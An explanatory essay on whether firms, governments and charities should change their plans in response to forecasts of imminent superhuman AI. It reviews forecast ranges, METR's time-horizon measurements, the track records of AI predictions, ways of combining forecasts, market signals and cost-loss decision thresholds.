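# Should organisations change their plans now because of forecasts of imminent superhuman AI?

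## What is being forecast, and what would an organisation be deciding?

AI forecasters estimate when machines will match or exceed people at mental work, and what will follow. People cite these estimates as reasons for firms, governments and charities to change their plans, for example by hiring fewer graduates, approving a power station or moving a grant budget. The estimates differ by decades. Some heads of AI companies expect machines to outperform the best human experts within a few years, while panels of outside forecasters expect comparable milestones around the middle of the century. Other observers expect powerful systems soon but think their effects will be slow. Organisations have to decide what to do before this disagreement is resolved.

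### Three events under one name

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people do. *Superhuman AI*, or superintelligence, means AI that exceeds the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effect, and means AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities across many years instead of a single year.

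Small changes in definition can move the forecast dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the human team checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a 69-year gap between two milestones that sound nearly alike.

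Even with the definition fixed, "arrival" can refer to three events, which Sarma and colleagues separate. The capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology from what it can do in tests to its use across organisations, can be slow. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. ChatGPT spread much faster, reaching 100 million users within two months of its launch, though opening an account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

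A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Which forecast matters more to an organisation depends on what it is worried about. A bank that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks has to watch capability, because attackers can use new capabilities before the rest of the economy reorganises. An education ministry planning courses for 2035 can mostly watch deployment and jobs.

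### The present range of forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is one of the best-known people forecasting early dates. In January 2025 he said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he said that comparable systems would almost certainly come by 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both statements in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought. The year 2026 is now nearly over, but the early dates have gained supporters. On 19 November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton 2026), an article for the defence news site Defense One, reported experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

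"As soon as" describes the early end of a forecast, and the middle may be years later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading figure among those who expect early arrival, thinks 2028 is the single most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. On these numbers, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

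*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the largest recent forecasting exercise outside the companies, which points to later dates. It surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on forecasting questions. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is a much higher bar than the usual meaning of AGI, but somewhat lower than superhuman AI. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. Requiring commercial availability, a cost limit and majority agreement makes the forecast date later than the date a laboratory first gets such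 a system working.

The panel's headline dates for AGI, 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster, assume that it arrives before 2100. Both groups gave that a median probability of 80%. Multiplying the experts' conditional forecasts by that probability gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though medians taken over different people don't multiply exactly. The institute collected these answers in April and May 2026, before the evidence that prompted the alarm in November. In an earlier account of the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

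| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Stated spread | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, early 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | "Almost certainly" by 2030 | Forethought |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | As good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI, by a lower bar than most definitions | About 2033 | Not given | Sarma and colleagues |
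| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years away | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Not given | Forethought |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | A panel majority agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | Not given | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | A panel majority agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |

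People inside and outside an AI company differ about as sharply. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. In it, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present job by then. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, adds that the survey reached 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026. It also reports that when the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's beliefs implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median staff member's implied 17.1%.

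The two groups largely agree on what AI can do today, and in both, people who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect more unemployment. So they disagree mainly about how fast capabilities will grow. Staff may know something the public doesn't, since 59% of them say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. Or people who already believed in fast progress may be more likely to apply to work at Anthropic. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and I suspect both are partly true.

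### What evaluators can measure now

Most of the November argument depended on a measurement published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's original chart showed the horizon of leading models doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In December 2025 METR put the horizon of one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours, as Sarma and colleagues note. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer. They found some capabilities still improving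 exponentially.

The doubling time of that trend is more certain than the time horizons themselves. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-estimated the trend allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

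A larger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from actual use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a test, but one this large should worry anyone who bases a staffing plan on benchmark scores.

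METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a fair summary but omits the interval and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

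Predicting superhuman AI from this acceleration requires a further inference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the inference into two claims. The first is that AI may soon fully automate AI research, and the second is that each advance may then speed up the next until AI reaches superintelligence. Davidson moved strongly towards the first claim and only moderately towards the second. Better AI supplies more research labour, but experiments also need computing power. A shortage of it could slow progress later, even though a doubling of research speed has not yet reached that limit.

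### Why the forecasts remain unverified

Superhuman AI and transformative AI have never arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting them correctly. Forecasters can check their predictions of smaller milestones once the predicted dates have passed, but those who are accurate on well-defined questions over months may not be accurate about an unprecedented event. People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Ord mentions an article in *Nature* arguing that current systems already qualify.

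Many of the forecasters also have a financial stake. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and a belief that superhuman AI is close raises the apparent value of a company that might build it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. METR added that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

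The forecasts may still be right. The people with the most to gain have often used the unreleased models, and investors who back a forecast lose money if it is wrong. But an organisation can't treat such forecasts as independent, particularly when several rest on the same partly hidden evidence.

### Two errors and four responses

A *false alarm* occurs when an organisation acts on a forecast of rapid change and the change does not come, or comes too late to make the action worthwhile. A *missed warning* occurs when an organisation fails to act on a forecast that proves right.

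| | Rapid change comes in time | Rapid change does not come in time |
|---|---|---|
| **The organisation acts** | Preparation can pay, if it was the right preparation | False alarm: money, staff or credibility lost |
| **The organisation does not act** | Missed warning: late, rushed or impossible adjustment | Ordinary plans continue at no extra cost |

The timing of the change matters as much as whether it comes at all. If a firm rebuilds itself for a change expected in 2028 and goes bankrupt in 2031, it has suffered a false alarm even if the change arrives in 2033. An organisation in the top-left cell can still fail, since a government might correctly foresee the automation of office work but retrain clerks for jobs that AI takes next. How likely rapid change must be to justify acting depends on how much harm each error would do.

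An organisation can also act on a forecast to different degrees. Suppose the board of an insurer with 500 claims handlers hears that AI will do all of the handlers' work by 2029. The insurer could *commit fully* by dismissing most of them now and signing a ten-year contract with a supplier. This would save the most money if the forecast is right. But it is close to an *irreversible commitment*, a decision that the insurer can't undo without losing most of what it spent. The handlers would take their knowledge of difficult claims with them.

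A *limited trial* would use AI for windscreen claims for six months while the handlers check its work. The insurer would learn how AI performs in its own offices, which public benchmarks don't measure, and could stop at little cost. But the trial would only test today's systems, so a poor result in 2026 wouldn't refute a forecast about 2029. Success with windscreen claims would also be weak evidence that AI could handle disputed injuries.

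The insurer could instead prepare a plan to be used later. It would put its records in order, negotiate retraining terms, draft the reorganisation and name a *trigger*, an observable event that starts the plan or forces a review. If an expectation were enough to meet the trigger, the insurer would be back to arguing about the forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration that the company can meet either by observing a doubled pace of progress or by expecting one. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, going by METR's report, thought that the company had already crossed it.

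The insurer could instead *wait*, keeping its present plans and reviewing them on a set date. Waiting has *option value* because it keeps the choice open until the insurer knows more. Whether waiting is safe depends on *lead time*, which is how long a preparation takes to become effective, and *warning time*, which is the interval between clear evidence of a change and its arrival. If retraining takes three years and clear evidence comes one year ahead, an insurer that waits for the evidence will finish retraining two years after the change arrives.

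Ord thinks that waiting for certainty is a mistake, because the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved before the events arrive. This argument is strong for a government facing society-wide change, but weaker for the insurer, which can watch its competitors and its own trial for signs that AI handles real claims. Ord objects just as firmly to picking whichever credible date suits one's existing plans. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The mayor could start by checking the roads and agreeing who would order an evacuation, without evacuating the town today.

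## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of superhuman AI, but the dates of many smaller predictions about AI have passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. His conclusion that almost everyone expected too little fits the view he already held, so the individual numbers deserve more attention than that conclusion.

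Most of the numbers come from the standing panel that gave the median AGI dates of 2047 and 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make new forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answered the same kinds of question. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he was scoring a group that included himself.

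| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
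| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

By Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. That estimate is a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

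Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will take six months, readers should expect it to take six to 18. This rule is hard to extend to longer forecasts because it could mean "up to a year late" or "up to three times as long". For Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast of 2026 or 2027, the latest date would be the end of 2028 under the first reading or early 2034 under the second.

Why was Todd himself too slow? In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points each time will forecast 10% after three more steps, while continued doubling gives 32%. (This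 breaks down near the top, since no score can double past 100%.)

Faster improvement in the models pushed nearly all six results in the table in the same direction, so they are closer to one large surprise than to six independent tests. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

### A group that got the benchmarks right

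A different group made much more accurate forecasts on some of the same topics. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most had found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Respondents were mostly junior, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The 421 forecasters' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the score on a test of software repairs (they forecast 88% and the result was 81%) and underestimated it on a test of cybersecurity competition tasks (62% against 82%). The panel that Todd joined made its forecasts months later, yet mostly expected less than 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. Some of the 421 were helped by answering after OpenAI's o3 model had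 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the companies reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

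Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks the tests measure progress towards it and the other doesn't. A good record on one-year forecasts can't show which of them is right about the tests, so it isn't enough to choose between their long-range forecasts.

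### The surprise in mathematics

Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a December 2024 survey of AI researchers who had published at leading venues. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

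Experts on the forecasting panel came closer. Tetlock and Karger report that their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues add that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. An early solution doesn't contradict a 60% chance by 2040, but that forecast implies only about a 6% chance a year if the chance stays the same in each of the 15 years until the event happens. Todd's figure was 7% by the end of 2027. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few who correctly predicted an early solution, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

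The open problems also help to answer a doubt about FrontierMath. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the test's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which raises the suspicion that training inflated the scores. The open problems had no existing solutions that could have leaked, so the jump in ability was real.

Forecasts of AI progress have been too early as well as too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that AI researchers in an earlier survey dated six milestones too early and six too late, usually by only a little. An organisation that now moves every AI forecast to an earlier date, because progress over the last 18 months was faster than expected, is assuming that forecasts will keep erring in the same direction. That assumption is reasonable for 2027 but much weaker for 2035.

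### Claims that failed

Company leaders' predictions with deadlines have a poor record when graded strictly. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small site AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September it had settled five and marked one correct, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were predictions about 2025: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. *2025 in AI predictions*, a round-up on the forum LessWrong, also judged Amodei "probably wrong" but said the true share of code written by AI might be fairly high. The ledger selects the most prominent predictions, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

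The yearly State of AI Report (2026) provides a larger record. Its team makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them the year after. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The latest ten did worse than usual, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. Many of the missed predictions came true after the deadline. In 2023, for example, the team predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened later. Counting partly right predictions as half, the team scored 75% on what AI companies would do, 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics, though the last two scores are based on only four predictions each.

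In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a detailed year-by-year forecast ending in 2026, which he reviewed in an interview (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He correctly predicted training runs costing over $100 million, a fight between the United States and China over chips, and AI agents in 2025 that browse the web and work alone for long periods. He admits to some luck with the exact years. Chip factories took longer to build than he expected. He also wrongly expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps with their own technology.

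In the ledger, Kokotajlo is marked right for predicting that agents would arrive in 2025, and Altman is marked wrong for saying that they would join the workforce that year. Both verdicts are fair, because agents existed but employers hadn't yet put them to work on the scale that Altman's phrase implies.

### Fast capabilities, little change in output

By contrast, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Kokotajlo's 2021 story also had no AI-driven GDP growth by 2026.

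Sales and use of AI both beat the forecasts. But $100 billion in yearly sales is only about a third of one percent of American output, and some of the customers are abroad. AI companies can therefore grow several times faster than expected while national statistics barely change.

Better tools may also take time to produce better results. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. They also cite research that found minimal effects on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. Both findings concern much weaker systems than today's, but an explanation that economists call the "productivity J-curve" would still apply. It holds that firms first spend on training, new software and reorganisation, and the gains show up in the figures only afterwards. If so, small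 early effects are consistent with either a large or a small eventual change.

Forecasts that nothing unusual will happen are also easy to get right but uninformative, as the State of AI Report points out. So the accurate forecasts that AI would have little economic effect by 2026 are only weak evidence about 2030. The panel's own median forecast, reported by Tetlock and Karger, is that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the experts answered.

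Security teams should therefore expect attackers' tools to improve faster than most published forecasts suggest, but personnel departments have less reason to assume that jobs will change as quickly.

### Why this record supports the long-range forecasts only in part

Forecasters of model scores can learn from their misses because new scores come out every few months, but forecasters of superhuman AI can't learn this way because it will arrive once, if at all. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. They also describe a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially after months of structured debate.

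*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how this skill declines on less ordinary ones.

Some critics say that AGI keeps being forecast the same number of years away. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* claims that Amodei twice put something like AGI two to three years away, 20 months apart. The reader compares this with Musk, who promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. A forum comment is weak evidence, however, and in surveys of researchers the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved closer between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047.

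Even the early part of a forecast depends on how the milestone is defined. The researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, but their forecast for the automation of all occupations didn't reach 10% until 2037. Their median dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart. A group whose median looks sceptical can still give a 10% chance to the very near future.

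Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded company leaders' claims as marketing spin, and that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. That suspicion is sensible, but it is not enough reason to dismiss their forecasts. In Todd's scoring, the superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were less accurate than the people with the most to gain.

Shared social circles may distort the picture more than money does. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies mix in the same networks, so they can all be wrong together. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

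*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. A board that hears ten well-informed people in San Francisco agree on 2028 has learned less than it seems.

Finally, forecasts change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip, and then became the schedule the chip industry worked to. Forecasts of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring it closer, but they may also provoke regulation that delays it. The recent accuracy of the bolder forecasts may partly reflect the investment they helped raise. If investors lose confidence, the forecasts could turn out wrong for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

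### Signals from computing, investment and markets

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people use to judge how near AGI is:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power for training | High | Necessary for new capabilities, but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can overinvest or underinvest |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants are unrepresentative |
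| Continued gains from larger models | Medium | May stop if methods or tests change |
| Specific arrival dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Forecasts of effects on output and jobs | Low | Experts lack a consensus, and the speed of diffusion is unclear |

A rating of "high" means that the signal is consistent and comes from independent sources, not that it predicts a date well. Even so, the rating for investment looks generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that the companies with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts, and that a company may spend heavily only because it fears a rival getting there first. Forecasts also haven't all moved in the same direction. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

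Interest rates could in principle offer evidence from people who aren't selling AI. In the standard economic model, the long-run interest rate after inflation is

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

where *δ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders have to offer them more. Take *δ* = 1%, *η* = 1 and growth of 2%, which gives a rate of 3%. If investors came to see a 20% chance of 15% growth in some future period, the rate for that period would rise to about 5.5%. Long-term inflation-linked bonds would show a jump of that size.

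If long-term interest rates stay low, investors as a group probably don't put a high probability on explosive growth soon. High rates are harder to interpret. They could come from government borrowing, a rush to finance data centres, or fear of a catastrophe, since people who expect one have little reason to save. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down and mask that expectation. Bond prices can at most reflect what investors believe, and investors may be as slow to recognise AI progress as the superforecasters were.

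Share prices are even more ambiguous. In the simplest model, if dividends grow with the economy, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by (*r* − *g*). Faster growth raises both *r* and *g*. If *η* = 1, the two increases cancel out and the price doesn't change. If *η* = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% halves the share's value, because investors discount the future more heavily. One AI company's share price is even weaker evidence about timelines. It may be high because investors expect the company to sell a lot of ordinary software, and investors who do expect superhuman AI may think that competitors or governments will take the profits.

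Prediction markets let people bet directly on when AGI will arrive, but they need an event that a judge can check. That event is usually narrower and easier to achieve than what most people mean by AGI, so the forecast dates are earlier. These markets also tie up bettors' money for years, and a rich participant can move the price when there are few traders.

### From disagreement to a spread of probabilities

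None of the evidence in this collection can identify a specific year. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought concludes that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He argues first that well-informed people from different fields disagree, and that anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that the others see things more clearly. His second argument is that the forecasters are far less certain than their reputations suggest. Even Kokotajlo leaves a 10% chance for dates beyond 2050. Ord worries that people who hear only Kokotajlo's median, which was then four years away, will take it to mean three to five years.

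*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how researchers combine survey forecasts in two steps. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers, then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgement. The simplest way to combine the curves is to average the probabilities at each date, because averaging the dates would hide the risk of early arrival, which a planner most needs to know about.

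Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, and his median is 2038. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and his probabilities for each presidential term add up to 76% by January 2037. The panel's expert forecasts come to about 20% by 2039. The panel's 5% figure for 2030 is an assumption for the example.

| Weighting | By about 2030 | By about 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo only | 50% | 76% |
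| Ord only | 20% | 50% |
| Expert panel only | 5% | 20% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 49% |
| Half on Kokotajlo, a quarter on each of the others | 31% | 56% |
| Half on the panel, a quarter on each of the others | 20% | 42% |

An organisation that relies on one forecaster could get a probability for 2030 anywhere from 5% to 50%. Combining the forecasts gives 20% to 31%, even if one source gets twice the weight of the others. The panel underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, which is a reason to favour the earlier dates. That preference should be modest, because Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI early were no better than others at predicting AI progress in 2025.

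The spread also needs to be updated regularly. METR's November report came out after Ord and Kokotajlo published their spreads, and it would justify moving some probability earlier. Probability also moves later as time passes without the event. Kokotajlo gave about 10% to the first year. If that year ends without such a system, the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%, which lowers the chance for the current presidential term from 28% to 20% and raises the chance for the next one from 35% to 39%.

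The three forecasts describe different events, and only Kokotajlo's is purely about what a system can do. A bank worried about cyberattacks can use his dates unchanged, but an employer worried about jobs should first add a delay for AI to come into wide use. With a delay of three years, Kokotajlo's probability for 2030 becomes the 10% he gives for 2027, and the equal-weight average drops from 25% to about 12%. For that employer, the guess about the delay affects the probability more than the choice of weights does.

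## How likely must rapid change be before acting pays?

Whether an organisation should act on a 25% chance of very capable AI by 2030 depends on how much acting costs and how much harm it would prevent. Weather forecasters have studied this kind of choice since the 1920s. A council, for example, has to decide whether to grit its roads before it knows if they will freeze.

### The cost-loss rule

Call the cost of protection *C*, the loss to someone without protection *L*, and the probability of the event *p*. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, compares the average expense of the two choices. Someone who always protects pays *C* every time. Someone who never protects pays *L* on a fraction *p* of occasions, which averages *pL*. Protection is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

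*p* > *C* / *L*

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability above which the action is worth its cost. In practice it is often low. Richardson cites studies that put it at 3% for people drying raisins, 2–5% for orchard owners, 1–12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. A grower who covers the raisins whenever the chance of rain is 4% will do it unnecessarily 24 times out of 25, but still save money over the years. So a false alarm doesn't show that the decision to act was wrong.

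Richardson's rule assumes that protection removes the whole loss. Preparation for rapid AI progress will usually prevent only part of the harm. If it averts a share *e* of the loss, it saves *eL*, and the rule becomes

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose a firm would lose $50 million if AI transformed its market while it was unprepared. A small preparation costs $2 million and averts 40% of the loss, or $20 million, so it pays on average if the probability of transformation is above 2/20, or 10%. A large preparation costs $18 million and averts 90% of the loss, or $45 million, so its threshold is 18/45, or 40%.

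The firm should choose the large preparation over the small one only if the probability of rapid change is above 64%. The large one costs $16 million more and averts $25 million more in losses if rapid change happens, and 16/25 is 64%. The 40% threshold applies only when the alternative is no preparation at all. The table adds the cost of each preparation to the average loss that remains.

| Probability of the change | Do nothing | Small preparation | Large preparation |
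|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $18.25 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $8 million | $19 million |
| 35% | $17.5 million | $12.5 million | $19.75 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $17 million | $20.5 million |
| 70% | $35 million | $23 million | $21.5 million |

At 50% the large preparation beats doing nothing, but the small one beats both.

Anyone who puts the probability of rapid change between 10% and 64% should recommend the small preparation, so two forecasters whose estimates are 20% and 35% should give the same advice. The combined forecasts for 2030 ranged from 20% to 31%, so the choice of weights would not change this firm's decision. Of the individual forecasts, only the 5% assumed for the expert panel would justify doing nothing.

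However, the forecasts are about AI, while *p* is the probability that the firm suffers the loss. Allowing three years for AI to spread cut the equal-weight figure from 25% to about 12%. If the firm also thought its own market had only an even chance of being affected, *p* would be about 6% and the small preparation would no longer be worth its cost.

Errors in the other numbers matter just as much. If the small preparation averted 20% of the loss instead of 40%, its threshold would double to 20%. If the loss were also $25 million instead of $50 million, the threshold would double again to 40%. Boards tend to argue about the date, but they may know least about *e*, because nobody has yet seen how well preparation for superhuman AI works.

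Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared machine-learning weather models with conventional ones on several weather-dependent decisions, and found that a model's forecasting performance did not reliably carry over to the decisions. The firm's example shows one way this can happen, since revising an estimate from 20% to 35% would not change what the firm should do, but the smaller revision from 8% to 12% would.

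### When the firm cannot afford the loss

The rule minimises average expense over many occasions. That suits a council that grits its roads every winter, but the firm faces this change once, and a $50 million loss might ruin it.

Economists deal with this by measuring outcomes in *utility* instead of money. Utility is how much an outcome matters to the person or organisation concerned. Economists often assume that every doubling of wealth matters equally, so a loss hurts more the closer it comes to taking everything. If a firm worth $60 million decides in this way, the threshold for the small preparation falls from 10% to about 3%, and the threshold for moving up to the large one falls from 64% to about 54%.

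Stephenson (2025) extends the cost-loss model to calculate how widely losses vary as well as their average. At a probability of 20%, the firm's small preparation has an average total cost of $8 million with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $12 million. The large one averages $19 million with a standard deviation of $2 million. A firm with thin reserves might pay the extra $11 million for a more predictable cost, but a conglomerate that could absorb the loss should choose the small preparation.

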